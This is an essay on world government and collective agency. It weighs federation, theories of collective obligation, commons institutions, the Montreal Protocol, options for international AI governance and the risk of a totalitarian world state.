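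The American union failed to prevent a civil war. Slave and free states had balanced each other in the Senate for decades, so each side could block the other, and the union never settled its most divisive question, slavery. When the southern states seceded, they had militias to fight with, and the war killed more than 600,000 people. Supporters of a world state can fairly argue that a monopoly of force would have made secession harder, although countries with strong central governments have civil wars too. A federation of nuclear states might not survive one such failure, so separating warheads from missiles matters more to Deudney's case than the federation's constitution.

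### Riker on why states federate

The political scientist William Riker studied the bargains behind federations in *Federalism* (1964) and concluded that two conditions were always present. Those who offered the bargain wanted to expand their territory, usually to meet an outside threat or prepare for further expansion, but could not or would not use conquest. Those who accepted gave up some independence because they wanted protection from such a threat or a share in the gains. The Americans of 1787 fit this account well, since British troops occupied frontier forts and Spain controlled the mouth of the Mississippi.

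Riker's conditions would be hard for a world federation to meet, because it would have no outsiders to fear or conquer. Later writers have pointed out that some federations, such as India and Belgium, began differently, as a way to hold together a country that already existed. A world federation could not begin this way, because there is no world state to hand powers down to its regions.

A defender of Deudney could answer that the weapons are now the threat, but this answer only partly works. A common enemy gives each member a reason to want its partners strong, whereas states that fear each other want each other weak. So they are unlikely to pool their forces, but they might agree to lock them up. Riker's thesis therefore seems to count more against a world state with an army than against a union whose main purpose is mutual restraint.

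### Two ways of voting in the European Union

The European Union comes closest to testing what happens when states share decisions without merging. Its Council, where ministers from the 27 governments meet, uses different voting rules for different subjects. Trade and most legislation need a qualified majority, normally at least 55 per cent of the members (15 countries) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a measure normally takes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the population. Foreign policy, taxation and the admission of new members generally require unanimity, although an abstention does not block a decision.

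Unanimity among the EU's 27 governments is hard to reach. If each government independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposal, all 27 would agree only about 25 per cent of the time. In practice they bargain, so the EU decides more often than this, but the last government to agree can demand concessions. Slovakia, for example, held up the EU's nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia, which included a ban on imports of liquefied natural gas, while its prime minister, Robert Fico, sought commitments on energy prices and the car industry. The EU adopted the package in October 2025.

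Two months later, on 12 December 2025, the Council decided by qualified majority to keep about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank frozen indefinitely. It used a treaty clause meant for economic emergencies. Until then, EU countries had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so a single government could have released the money by refusing. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the decision and the other 25 countries voted in favour. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the move unlawful.

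The EU looks like an agent in both cases, since it formed a policy and its members largely carried it out. The second decision also made its policy more stable, because one government could no longer reverse it by doing nothing. But the majority did this by choosing a procedure under which two objections could not block the decision, on a subject close to foreign policy, where members had been promised a veto. If a union can choose its voting rule to get the outcome it wants, the veto protects members less than they expected when they joined.

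In other fields the EU is a far stronger agent. It negotiates trade agreements as one party, and its Court of Justice can fine governments that break its laws. It is weakest on the use of force. Six countries signed a treaty in 1952 to create a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954, even with Soviet troops in the middle of Germany. Riker's outside threat was present but not enough, perhaps because the United States was already protecting western Europe.

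A world federation could copy the EU's voting rule, but the states whose consent matters most would not like the result. Among the 193 members of the United Nations, a qualified majority would require 107 countries with 65 per cent of the world's people. The United States, Russia, Britain and France together have about 8 per cent of the world's population and about nine tenths of its nuclear warheads. They could not block anything by themselves under this rule, so they would presumably insist on a veto, as they did in 1945.

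## The case that humanity can act together without becoming an agent

States would find it so hard to agree on a world federation that it matters whether humanity could manage without one. Supporters of global governance think it could, and Assadi lists strong coordination among many actors as an alternative to a world government. People also often say that humanity ought to end extreme poverty or prevent nuclear war, but it is hard to see how humanity could have such duties if it is not the sort of thing that can act.

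### The agency objection

When a state collapses, someone may be starving while her neighbours starve too and no organisation can help her. If she has a right to food, someone must have a duty to see that she gets it, but no particular person or institution seems to. Wringe argues in *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions And Pluralism* that the duty falls on everyone now alive, taken together, because otherwise people would lose their rights when they most needed them.

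Many philosophers think that humanity cannot have duties. Their argument, the agency objection, runs as follows:

1. If a group has a duty to do something, it can do it.
2. Only an agent can do things, in the sense of "can" that matters for duties.
3. Humanity is not an agent.
4. So humanity has no duties.

Wringe grants that humanity is not an agent and rejects the second premise. His earlier reply, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), concerns groups that could become agents:

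1. You can have a duty to do something you cannot do yet, if you are able to put yourself in a position to do it.
2. The members of some unorganised groups could organise them into agents.
3. Such a group could then do things that it cannot do now.
4. So an unorganised group can have duties if its members could organise it into an agent.

For example, a borrower with an empty wallet still has to repay a loan if she can get the money from the bank. Wringe argues that individuals can make a group into an agent. This answers the objection that becoming an agent is itself an action, which a group that is not an agent could never take. If the founders of a company had to be a company already, no company could ever have started.

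That answer seems right, but the argument needs more than a mere possibility that humanity could organise itself. Wringe says that nobody can show by reflection alone that the world's population could not do so. However, the borrower has her duty only if there is a bank she can actually reach. Albertzart's example is running 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, which is humanly possible but which most of us cannot have a duty to do. On Wringe's 2010 argument, humanity would have a duty to control a dangerous technology only if it could organise itself in time, and it is unclear whether it could.

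### What people can do together

Wringe's later reply does not require humanity to be able to become an agent. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020), he distinguishes what a single agent can do from what several people can do together. Suppose a boat is sinking close to shore and only some passengers can swim. If the swimmers jump out, the crew can get everyone else to land, but one swimmer jumping out would not be enough. There is no time to set up a way of making decisions.

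The swimmers are not a group agent, but if they stay aboard and the others drown, they cannot excuse themselves by claiming that they could not have saved the others. They could have done it together, though none of them could have done it alone. Wringe thinks this is the sense of "can" that matters when we ask whether an unorganised group has a duty.

*Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) argues that unorganised collections of people can be agents with duties. But Wringe thinks we should not call a group an agent merely because its members can do something together. Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn could together make the 2017 British election a close contest, but they were rivals, not a single agent.

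The boat is an easy case because each swimmer can see what to do. Felix Pinkert proposes that people can do something together only if one way of doing it stands out and each person believes her part is needed, or if they know steps that would get them to that position. Humanity would probably fail this test for most global problems. Wringe objects that rescuers might save a whole crew one person at a time, without believing at the start that they could save everyone. He also points out that Pinkert's condition would let people escape their duties by spreading pessimism. If I convinced everyone that a workable plan to end hunger would fail, we would no longer be able to carry it out in Pinkert's sense, so we would have no duty to.

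The objection about gloom is convincing when someone has talked others out of a plan that would have worked, but less so when nobody knows of a plan, because then people aren't using their ignorance to avoid their duties.

Distrust raises a similar problem. Holly Lawford-Smith says that German soldiers in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler, because each had good reason not to trust the others. Wringe replies that they would have stopped him if each had tried in the right way, so in his sense of "could", they could have. States in an arms race could likewise all disarm tomorrow in Wringe's sense, but this gives none of them a reason to expect the others to do it.

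### Able but not obliged

Stephanie Collins agrees with Wringe that humanity can do things without being an agent, but denies that it has duties. Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that an unorganised group is able to produce an outcome if each member can play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. Humanity is therefore able to make the Earth uninhabitable, and the people who can touch their noses are able, as a group, to do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. The test excludes flukes, so fifty philosophers chosen at random are not able to all hit the bull's eye at darts, because at least one would usually miss. By this test, humanity is able to leave a weapon unbuilt, because each person could refuse to work on it.

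Collins argues that an unorganised group cannot have duties, because it cannot make decisions and only something that can make decisions can have a duty. Even if every person on Earth decided to halt climate change, there would be some eight billion separate decisions, each controlled by the person who made it. An online debate might bring everyone to the same view, but each participant would still have the final say over what she did. Collins defends the link between duties and decisions on the grounds that duties are meant to guide action by prompting decisions, which is why we don't make demands of infants or volcanoes. If aliens ordered humanity through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change, no single listener could simply decide to do it.

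One possible answer, from Wringe's 2010 paper, is that the one who has a duty need not be the one we address. Small children at the theatre ought not to make much noise, but we address their parents, who have a duty to keep them quiet. Similarly, the German people in 1945 may have had a duty to bring Nazi leaders to trial even though they had no state that could do so. No individual German could hold a trial, but each could have had a duty to help create a just legal system.

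The comparison with children may help Collins more than Wringe. We naturally say that toddlers have no duty to be quiet and that only their parents have a duty in the matter. Similarly, one could say that it would have been good if Germany had put its former leaders on trial, and that individual Germans had duties because of this.

In *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, Wringe (2025) argues that people can appropriately feel collective regret over a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, provided that they could have helped to prevent it and that a suitable collective agent could have been formed. He takes this to suggest that the unorganised group had a duty. But regret does not always imply a duty. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road may rightly feel terrible, even though he did nothing wrong.

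### Whom we address when we say "we"

Lawford-Smith thinks demands addressed to humanity usually misfire. In *What 'We'?* (2015), she allows that some are shorthand for a demand on each person. If a charity asks the global community to pay for mosquito nets, every donation does some good, so it makes sense to ask each of us to give. But suppose three people could push-start a broken-down car together, and two refuse to help. The third has no duty to push uselessly on her own. At most, she has a duty to push if the others will.

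Action against a dangerous technology looks more like pushing a car that one person can't move alone. If one laboratory stops work, it may achieve nothing if the rest continue, and telling humanity to stop leaves open what that laboratory should do when the others refuse.

Lawford-Smith would replace humanity's supposed duties with two kinds of duty that individuals can carry out. One is to be responsive to other people, by noticing when several could achieve something together and fitting in with what the others are doing. This can be enough when strangers on a train need to restrain an attacker. It works less well when people disagree about the aim or have to play complicated and different roles, as they do with climate change. The other duty, which she adopts from Collins's earlier work, is to take steps towards forming a group that can act. People can do this by saying they will cooperate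 if others do, persuading reluctant people, or acting first once enough people are willing.

These steps take little effort, but they may not be enough. Lawford-Smith admits that people who are all willing to cooperate may still fail to agree on what to do or who should lead. She also accepts that, on her view, if no agent could have prevented a disaster, we can regret the suffering but cannot call it avoidable. That is hard to believe about a nuclear war that every government could have helped to prevent. Collins's view is better here, because she can say that humanity was able to avoid the war even though it had no duty to.

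### A duty to build institutions

As Lawford-Smith says, she and Wringe agree on much of what individuals ought to do, but they disagree about why. Wringe derives each person's duty from a duty that humanity already has, whereas Lawford-Smith derives it from the good that an organised group could do.

Wringe derives individual duties from a general principle. If a group ought to do something, and your action is part of some set of members' actions that would achieve it, you have some duty to perform that action, though other considerations may outweigh it. Lawford-Smith's car example is a problem for this principle. If the three people ought to push the car, the principle implies that the third person has some duty to push even while the other two sit by the road. Wringe could reply that other considerations easily outweigh this duty, but it is odd to think the third person has it at all.

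Wringe's more specific conclusion about institutions is easier to accept. If a group has an urgent duty that its members are unlikely to fulfil without organising, each member should do what she can to promote forms of organisation that would let the group fulfil it. He counts a duty as urgent enough if neglecting it would lead to many serious violations of basic rights, such as the right to physical security. Preventing a nuclear war would surely qualify, but keeping pavements free of litter would not justify even a loose federation of states.

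This duty is much heavier for a foreign minister than for a farmer, who can do little more than vote or join a campaign. It also does not require a particular arrangement, since either an inspectorate or a treaty would be enough if it worked.

Wringe adds that people have some duty to support suitable institutions where they already exist, and he recognises that this could mean supporting unjust ones. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, for instance, argues that the present economic order helps to violate the rights of the poor, but that order might still be able to end hunger. Wringe tentatively answers that people who take part in such institutions should also try to make them more just. This seems reasonable for an institution that its members can reform, but it would be a poor reason to support a world government that nobody could change.

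### How the fishers of Alanya shared the sea

If people have a duty to build institutions, they need to know which kinds work. People who share a resource can sometimes manage it without state control or private ownership, though many economists used to think they would ruin it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). One, drawn from Fikret Berkes's research, is a fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where about a hundred fishers worked from small boats. In the early 1970s, they sometimes fought over the best fishing spots, and the competition raised their costs.

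Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system. Each September, they list everyone who has a licence and every usable fishing site, with the sites far enough apart that one net does not block the fish from the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting places. From September to January, each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May, each moves one site west every day. Because the fish migrate along the coast, this gives everybody a fair chance at the best sites.

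The system needs hardly any policing. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site is there at dawn and notices anyone who has taken it. The others back him up because they want the same protection when their turn comes. They settle their few disputes in the local coffee house.

Ostrom compared cases like this with others that had failed, and found eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

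- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what users contribute is in proportion to what they take.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- Governments let the users organise themselves.
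- Large systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

Alanya did not meet all of these, and Ostrom rated its institutions as fragile. The fishers also lived under a state, unlike people in Hobbes's state of nature. They gave a copy of their list to the mayor and the police every year, and a fisher who killed a rival would have faced a Turkish court. The case shows that a ruler need not make or enforce every rule, but it does not show that people could share the sea so peacefully without a state.

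### Keohane on cooperation without a dominant power

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that institutions can keep states cooperating after the decline of a hegemon, a dominant state that makes and enforces the rules. Some theorists had thought that states under anarchy could not cooperate without one. Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each state helps the others just by pursuing its own interests. To cooperate, states have to change what they would otherwise have done.

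In Keohane's view, institutions make such changes worthwhile without forcing anyone. They give each government information about what the others are doing, and they make bargaining easier because governments do not have to start again with every new problem. They also bring the same states together repeatedly on many subjects, so a government that cheats on one agreement may lose the trust it needs for another.

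The repeated arms game shows that a disarmament treaty is easier to sustain when states detect breaches quickly. If each of two states would notice a breach within a year, they keep the treaty as long as the probability *d* that another year will follow is at least one third. If a breach goes unnoticed for *n* years, the cheat gets 4 points in each of those years and 1 point a year afterwards, so keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating only if *dⁿ* is at least one third. That requires a *d* of at least about 0.80 for a five-year delay and about 0.90 for a ten-year delay. An inspectorate that found breaches sooner could therefore save a treaty even if it had no power to punish anyone.

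One of Keohane's examples is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. When the Iranian revolution cut supplies in 1979, governments and companies rushed to buy oil, and the price more than doubled. When Iraq and Iran went to war the next year, the agency encouraged its members to use their stocks instead of bidding against each other, and prices rose much less. But stocks were unusually high in 1980, so the agency's role doesn't fully explain the difference. Its members were also mostly military allies, and Keohane was writing mainly about economic relations among rich market economies. His argument is weaker for rivals who fear attack.

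### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest example of global cooperation is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying this ozone. At first, the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The members later agreed to phase them out completely by 1996, with more time for developing countries.

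Two features of the treaty made it attractive to join. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later restrictions covered exports to non-members and trade in products such as refrigerators. The more countries joined, the more trade an outsider would lose. Richer members also paid the extra costs that developing countries faced in switching to other chemicals, through a fund that began work in 1991 and has provided more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help.

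Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. The UN Environment Programme estimates that they have phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

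The treaty has also survived serious cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. This did not require a world police force, although the breach took about six years to discover.

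Protecting the ozone layer was unusually easy in one respect, because the United States had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, unlike a state in the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The estimated benefits to the country were about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if others joined in. The United States was also the most powerful country in the world and pressed others to agree, so this is not a clear case of cooperation without a hegemon.

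The Montreal Protocol is not a pure case of cooperation without an agent, either. Its members can tighten the timetable for phasing out a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. In practice they have decided by consensus. But their meeting has goals, forms judgements and acts on them through the treaty's fund and rules, so it could well be a group agent, though one that deals with a single subject and has states as its members. Humanity protected the ozone layer without becoming an agent itself, but probably with help from one that states created for the purpose.

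### Why a fast-moving military technology is harder

A new weapon lacks most of what made the ozone problem manageable:

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | A fast-moving military technology |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Worthwhile for a large country | May leave a country exposed to its rivals |
| Substitutes | Industry developed them | Often none that gives the same advantage |
| Detecting a breach | Air samples reveal emissions | States can hide research and software |
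| Time to respond | Years | Perhaps months or less |
| Excluding outsiders | Costs them trade | May push them to develop their own version |
| What to restrict | A list of known chemicals | Changes with each advance |

Several of Ostrom's conditions also fail. Penalties that start small are useless if the first breach could decide a war. The users can't easily monitor one another, because an inspector who learns enough to check a weapon may learn how to copy it. The fishers of Alanya had a decade for trial and error, but the technology might change beyond recognition in less time than that.

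Rivals can still cooperate on weapons when conditions are better, as they were for missiles, which are large, easy to count and slow to replace. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each side's inspectors had watched the other's missiles being destroyed. Even so, the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

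### One body or many for artificial intelligence

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020), is an early comparison of a single international AI organisation with several separate ones, based on the history of trade, environmental and security institutions. A single body would have more political influence, and governments would have fewer overlapping meetings to pay for and attend, which matters most to poor countries. But it might be slow to act and hard to reform, and it would have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that most accept.

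Other considerations depend on how a central body is designed. When there are several institutions, states can choose whichever suits them best, which may weaken the rules or let states bypass a deadlocked body. Separate institutions can also coordinate without a central one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be valuable, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and advised monitoring whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or were simply inadequate.

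The Montreal Protocol suggests that countries don't always have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Its members began with modest cuts and tightened them as more countries joined. This approach takes time, and it worked partly because the members agreed early on what they were trying to eliminate.

AI governance is still fragmented. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published non-binding AI principles. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can make rules. Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI systems, and the institutes have formed a network.

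The patchwork of AI rules shows some signs of becoming coordinated without a central authority. For example, the Council of Europe's treaty and the European Union's AI Act both define an AI system in much the same way as the OECD does. But the patchwork looks inadequate on military uses, because the treaty does not cover national defence and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

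## The case against any world-level agent

A world-level agent could be worse than the dangers it was meant to remove. Kant feared that a single power over everyone would become a despotism, and later critics have tried to explain why such a despotism might never end.

### Why totalitarian governments fell

The most detailed version of this argument is "The Totalitarian Threat", by the economist Bryan Caplan, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). Caplan describes totalitarian governments as trying to remake their people to fit an official ideology, through terror and control of the economy, the media and the armed forces. These governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to be short-lived or whether that was just luck.

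He thinks it was mostly luck. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it, and Hitler had no serious opponents at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems ended because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. Poor performance doesn't explain why they ended, since communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

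Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government can hide the comparison by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind its neighbours, who may eventually be able to remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma because its officials would see no better society elsewhere, and it could stagnate safely with nobody to overtake it.

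Caplan admits that there is little evidence, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. North Korea doesn't fit his argument well. It has lasted since 1948 beside a much richer South Korea, and power has passed from father to son twice, so rival states don't always bring such a government down, even over several generations. But some North Koreans have managed to escape, and under a world state there would be no other country to escape to.

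### Caplan's estimates

Caplan also estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
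| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

A government could use genetic screening to keep sceptics out of the ruling party. New technology could also extend a dictator's life, which would postpone the problem of finding a successor.

Caplan says these figures are guesses. If the number of countries could only stay the same or fall to one, his overall 5 per cent would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. The 25 per cent covers every way of getting to one country, including conquest, so it isn't an estimate for a democratic federation. However, Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. When Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one, Caplan replied that the democratic government could decay, and that no free countries would then be left outside it. He accepts that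 a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have often exaggerated such dangers.

### Limits on power

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Global Democracy* (2008), proposes a world parliament elected by everyone and a government that answers to it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, report that the political theorist Luis Cabrera's 2006 case for a world state rests mainly on global justice, but that he also insists it should be democratic. They find wide agreement among such writers on subsidiarity, the principle that each decision should be made at the lowest level that can handle it. A constitution could add courts, national control of the police and fixed terms of office, which would also address the danger of a dictator who never dies.

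A government that controlled enough force could ignore all of these design proposals. Germany was a federation with a democratic constitution when Hitler took office in January 1933, and within a year he had abolished the state parliaments. Switzerland and the United States have kept their constitutions for much longer, but always alongside other countries, so we can't infer from their record whether a constitution would hold if there were no other countries.

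Somewhat more evidence supports another reply, Deudney's point that a world government would have no foreign enemies to justify repression. Caplan himself cites Orwell's idea that hostile totalitarian states keep one another's ideologies alive. But a world government could still find enemies at home, as Stalin did when he accused loyal communists of sabotage.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports globalisation, argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". More than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when its government built a wall to stop them. A world federation could let people move freely among its members. Most people would then have more choice than they do now, since few countries admit everyone who wants to come. They could leave a country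 with a bad national government, but they would still live under the world government wherever they moved.

### A prize worth fighting for

Even if a world government kept to its constitution, people might fight over who controlled it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the realist Kenneth Waltz argued that states would entrust their safety to a central body only if it could protect them from one another. The more powerful the states were, the more force this body would need, and the more force it had, the more each state could gain by capturing it. The prospect of a world government would therefore lead states to prepare for a civil war.

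Suppose that control of the centre is worth *V* to a bloc of states, that the bloc would win a war for it with probability *p*, and that the war would cost it *c*. If the constitution gives the bloc a share *s* of that value in peacetime, it gains by fighting only if (*p* − *s*)*V* is greater than *c*. For example, if the bloc has a 50 per cent chance of winning, a 30 per cent share and a war cost of 10, it would not fight over a centre worth 40, because its expected gain before the cost of war is only 8. If the centre were worth 100, that gain would be 20 and the bloc would fight.

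A valuable centre is therefore dangerous when some bloc has less power under the constitution than it could expect to win by force. Tännsjö's parliament would create such a gap for the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people but accounted for over a third of its military spending in 2024. Giving strong states extra votes or a veto would narrow the gap but make the parliament less democratic. The founders could instead give the centre so few powers that it was hardly worth capturing. This seems the better answer, though it is hard to reconcile with Waltz's point that the centre must be strong enough to protect its members.

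Defenders of a world government can also say that fighting would be harder once states had disarmed. The historical evidence is mixed. James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, which killed about 3 million people, and about 127 civil wars, which killed about 16 million. Putting people under one government doesn't guarantee peace. But Fearon and Laitin also found that ethnic and religious diversity made little difference to the risk of civil war once they allowed for income. Poverty, weak government and a large population mattered more, and a world state could not avoid having a large population.

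### Mistakes with nothing to compare them to

Caplan also argues for keeping governments separate because people can see which policies work when different countries try different ones. From 1957, drug companies sold thalidomide in dozens of countries as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped because a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. A single world regulator might also have refused, but if it had approved the drug, no country would have been spared.

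Suppose ten countries of equal size each have a regulator with a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful drug. On average, these regulators would expose as many people to the drug as a single world regulator with the same error rate. But if they decide independently, the chance that all ten approve it is one in ten billion, and the countries that refuse it help to reveal the harm. In practice, regulators copy one another, so the advantage is smaller.

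A democratic world government would have other ways to discover its mistakes. Caplan notes that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A free press and an opposition make bad news harder to suppress. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. This is evidence that criticism from within can partly replace rivals, although the democracies Sen had in mind could also learn from other countries.

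A federation could leave most policies to its members and still compare the results. It could not do this for policies that have to be the same everywhere, such as a limit on the world's total carbon emissions, but neither could separate states. The objection is therefore strong against a world state that regulates medicines and schools, but weak against one that deals only with global problems.

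Mistakes about values are harder to detect, and a world government might lock them in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes H. G. Wells's 1901 vision of a "New Republic" dominated by Britain and America, with a mission to civilise everyone else. Many educated people in those countries would have thought this enlightened. If they had built a lasting New Republic, it might have preserved their ideas about empire.

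One safeguard is to make the constitution easy to amend, but then a would-be tyrant could amend it too. A constitution that is hard to change protects its bad provisions along with its good ones. The founders could require every generation to renew the union or let it lapse. This would limit lock-in, but each renewal would create an opportunity for the civil war that Waltz predicted.

### Self-government

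In *What's Wrong With a World State*, his reply to Wendt's talk at Hiram College, Burns (2015) objects to the loss of national life itself. He quotes Churchill's speech about Britain's "finest hour" and says a world state would leave no more such hours, because there would be no country to defend and no enemy to defend it against. This is a poor reason to accept the risk of war. People can also be brave in an epidemic or an earthquake, and nobody thinks we should keep those for that reason.

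Burns argues more convincingly that constitutional limits work only if judges and officials have the character to uphold them. He thinks that people acquire this character from their families, religions and nations, and that a world state would erode their attachments to these in the name of a common humanity. On this view, training officials would not be enough, since the guards at Auschwitz were well trained too. He sees the European Union as a warning because he thinks it has replaced self-government with rule by bureaucrats.

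A world government would not have to run schools or churches, and the EU leaves education mainly to its members. Switzerland has four national languages, and its citizens are loyal to both their canton and their country. Burns's argument about distance is stronger. Turnout in elections to the European Parliament fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2014, and was only 51 per cent in 2024. In a world parliament with 1,000 seats allocated by population, India would have about 178 seats and the United States about 42, while Norway would have less than one.

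John Rawls and Michael Walzer argued against a world state without relying on Burns's patriotism. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that a world government would be either a despotism or a fragile empire whose regions kept fighting for their freedom. He also thought it good for people to belong to a particular culture and share in its public life, which requires some room for each people to govern itself. In "Governing the Globe" (2000), Walzer placed possible arrangements on a scale from a single world state to anarchy and judged them by how well they served peace, justice, cultural difference and individual freedom. He preferred an arrangement in between, with stronger international bodies and regional unions but no single centre.

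Defenders of world democracy reply that separate states already deny people a say in decisions that affect them. Norwegians have no vote on Chinese or American carbon emissions, and even less than one seat in a world parliament would give them more representation than they now have in the American Congress. Ghassim and Pauli describe David Held as arguing that decisions that shape people's lives have moved beyond national control, so people need global democratic institutions to keep control of their lives.

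Cabrera adds, in *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020), that people should be able to challenge their own states before a higher body. The European Court of Human Rights provides evidence that this can work. In 1981 it ruled in favour of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man from Northern Ireland, where sex between men was still a crime, and Britain changed the law the next year. Rawls and Walzer focus on a people's freedom to run its own affairs, while Cabrera focuses more on the individuals whom a people may mistreat. To protect those individuals, a world government would have to overrule some peoples.

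### Whether there is a global people

A parliament also depends on voters who accept losing. They may do so more readily if they think of the majority as their own people. Critics of world democracy say no global people exists. If they are right, a world election would only allow some nations to outvote others, without giving anyone the authority to govern.

The argument may also rule out nation states that already exist. When Italy united in 1861, perhaps one person in ten spoke Italian, and the new state made most of its people into Italians afterwards. A people also cannot create itself by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote. But this history is not entirely reassuring, because states often made their peoples through conscription and war.

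The absence of a global people would not prevent a world body from being an agent. On Pettit's account, a group's members need only go along with an authorised voice, and people can do so without feeling that they belong together. But the absence of a global people would make it harder for that agent to claim to act for humanity.

Some people already say they think of humanity when they vote, but saying so is easier than letting a foreign majority raise their taxes. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain which group they defend when voting. One third chose their fellow citizens or, in some cases, Europeans, while 22 per cent chose humans and 20 per cent chose all sentient beings.

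### Surveys on world government

Many critics and some supporters of world government assume that the public opposes it. Ghassim and Pauli tested this assumption by surveying about 42,000 people in 17 countries with 54 per cent of the world's population. They surveyed Britain in 2018; Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019; and Australia, Canada, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Turkey in 2021. The national samples ranged from 1,017 to 3,609 people.

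Each person got one version of the proposal, chosen at random. One version mentioned only a world government. Another described a democratic one in which everyone would have a say, through "free and fair elections" or some other form of participation. In a third, the world government would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues", such as climate change, poverty and peace, and national governments would handle other matters. Further versions combined these descriptions or used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

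| Version of the proposal | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| For global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic, for global issues | 69% | 72% |
| For global issues such as the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, for global issues such as the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries rejected the unspecified version, but a majority in every country except the United States supported a democratic government for global issues. Support for the democratic version ranged from 75 to 82 per cent in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary, but was 56 per cent in Russia. Among Americans who answered, 55 per cent opposed the democratic version and 70 per cent opposed the unspecified one, though nearly a third of the American sample gave no answer.

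Support tended to be higher in populous, poor, unfree and weak countries. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people there may hope for more influence or freedom, while citizens of powerful countries fear losing their position. If so, people who gave the same answer may have wanted quite different governments. The respondents also came from online panels, which miss people without internet access, and the questions did not mention taxes, armies or the possibility of being outvoted.

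### Costs and campaigns

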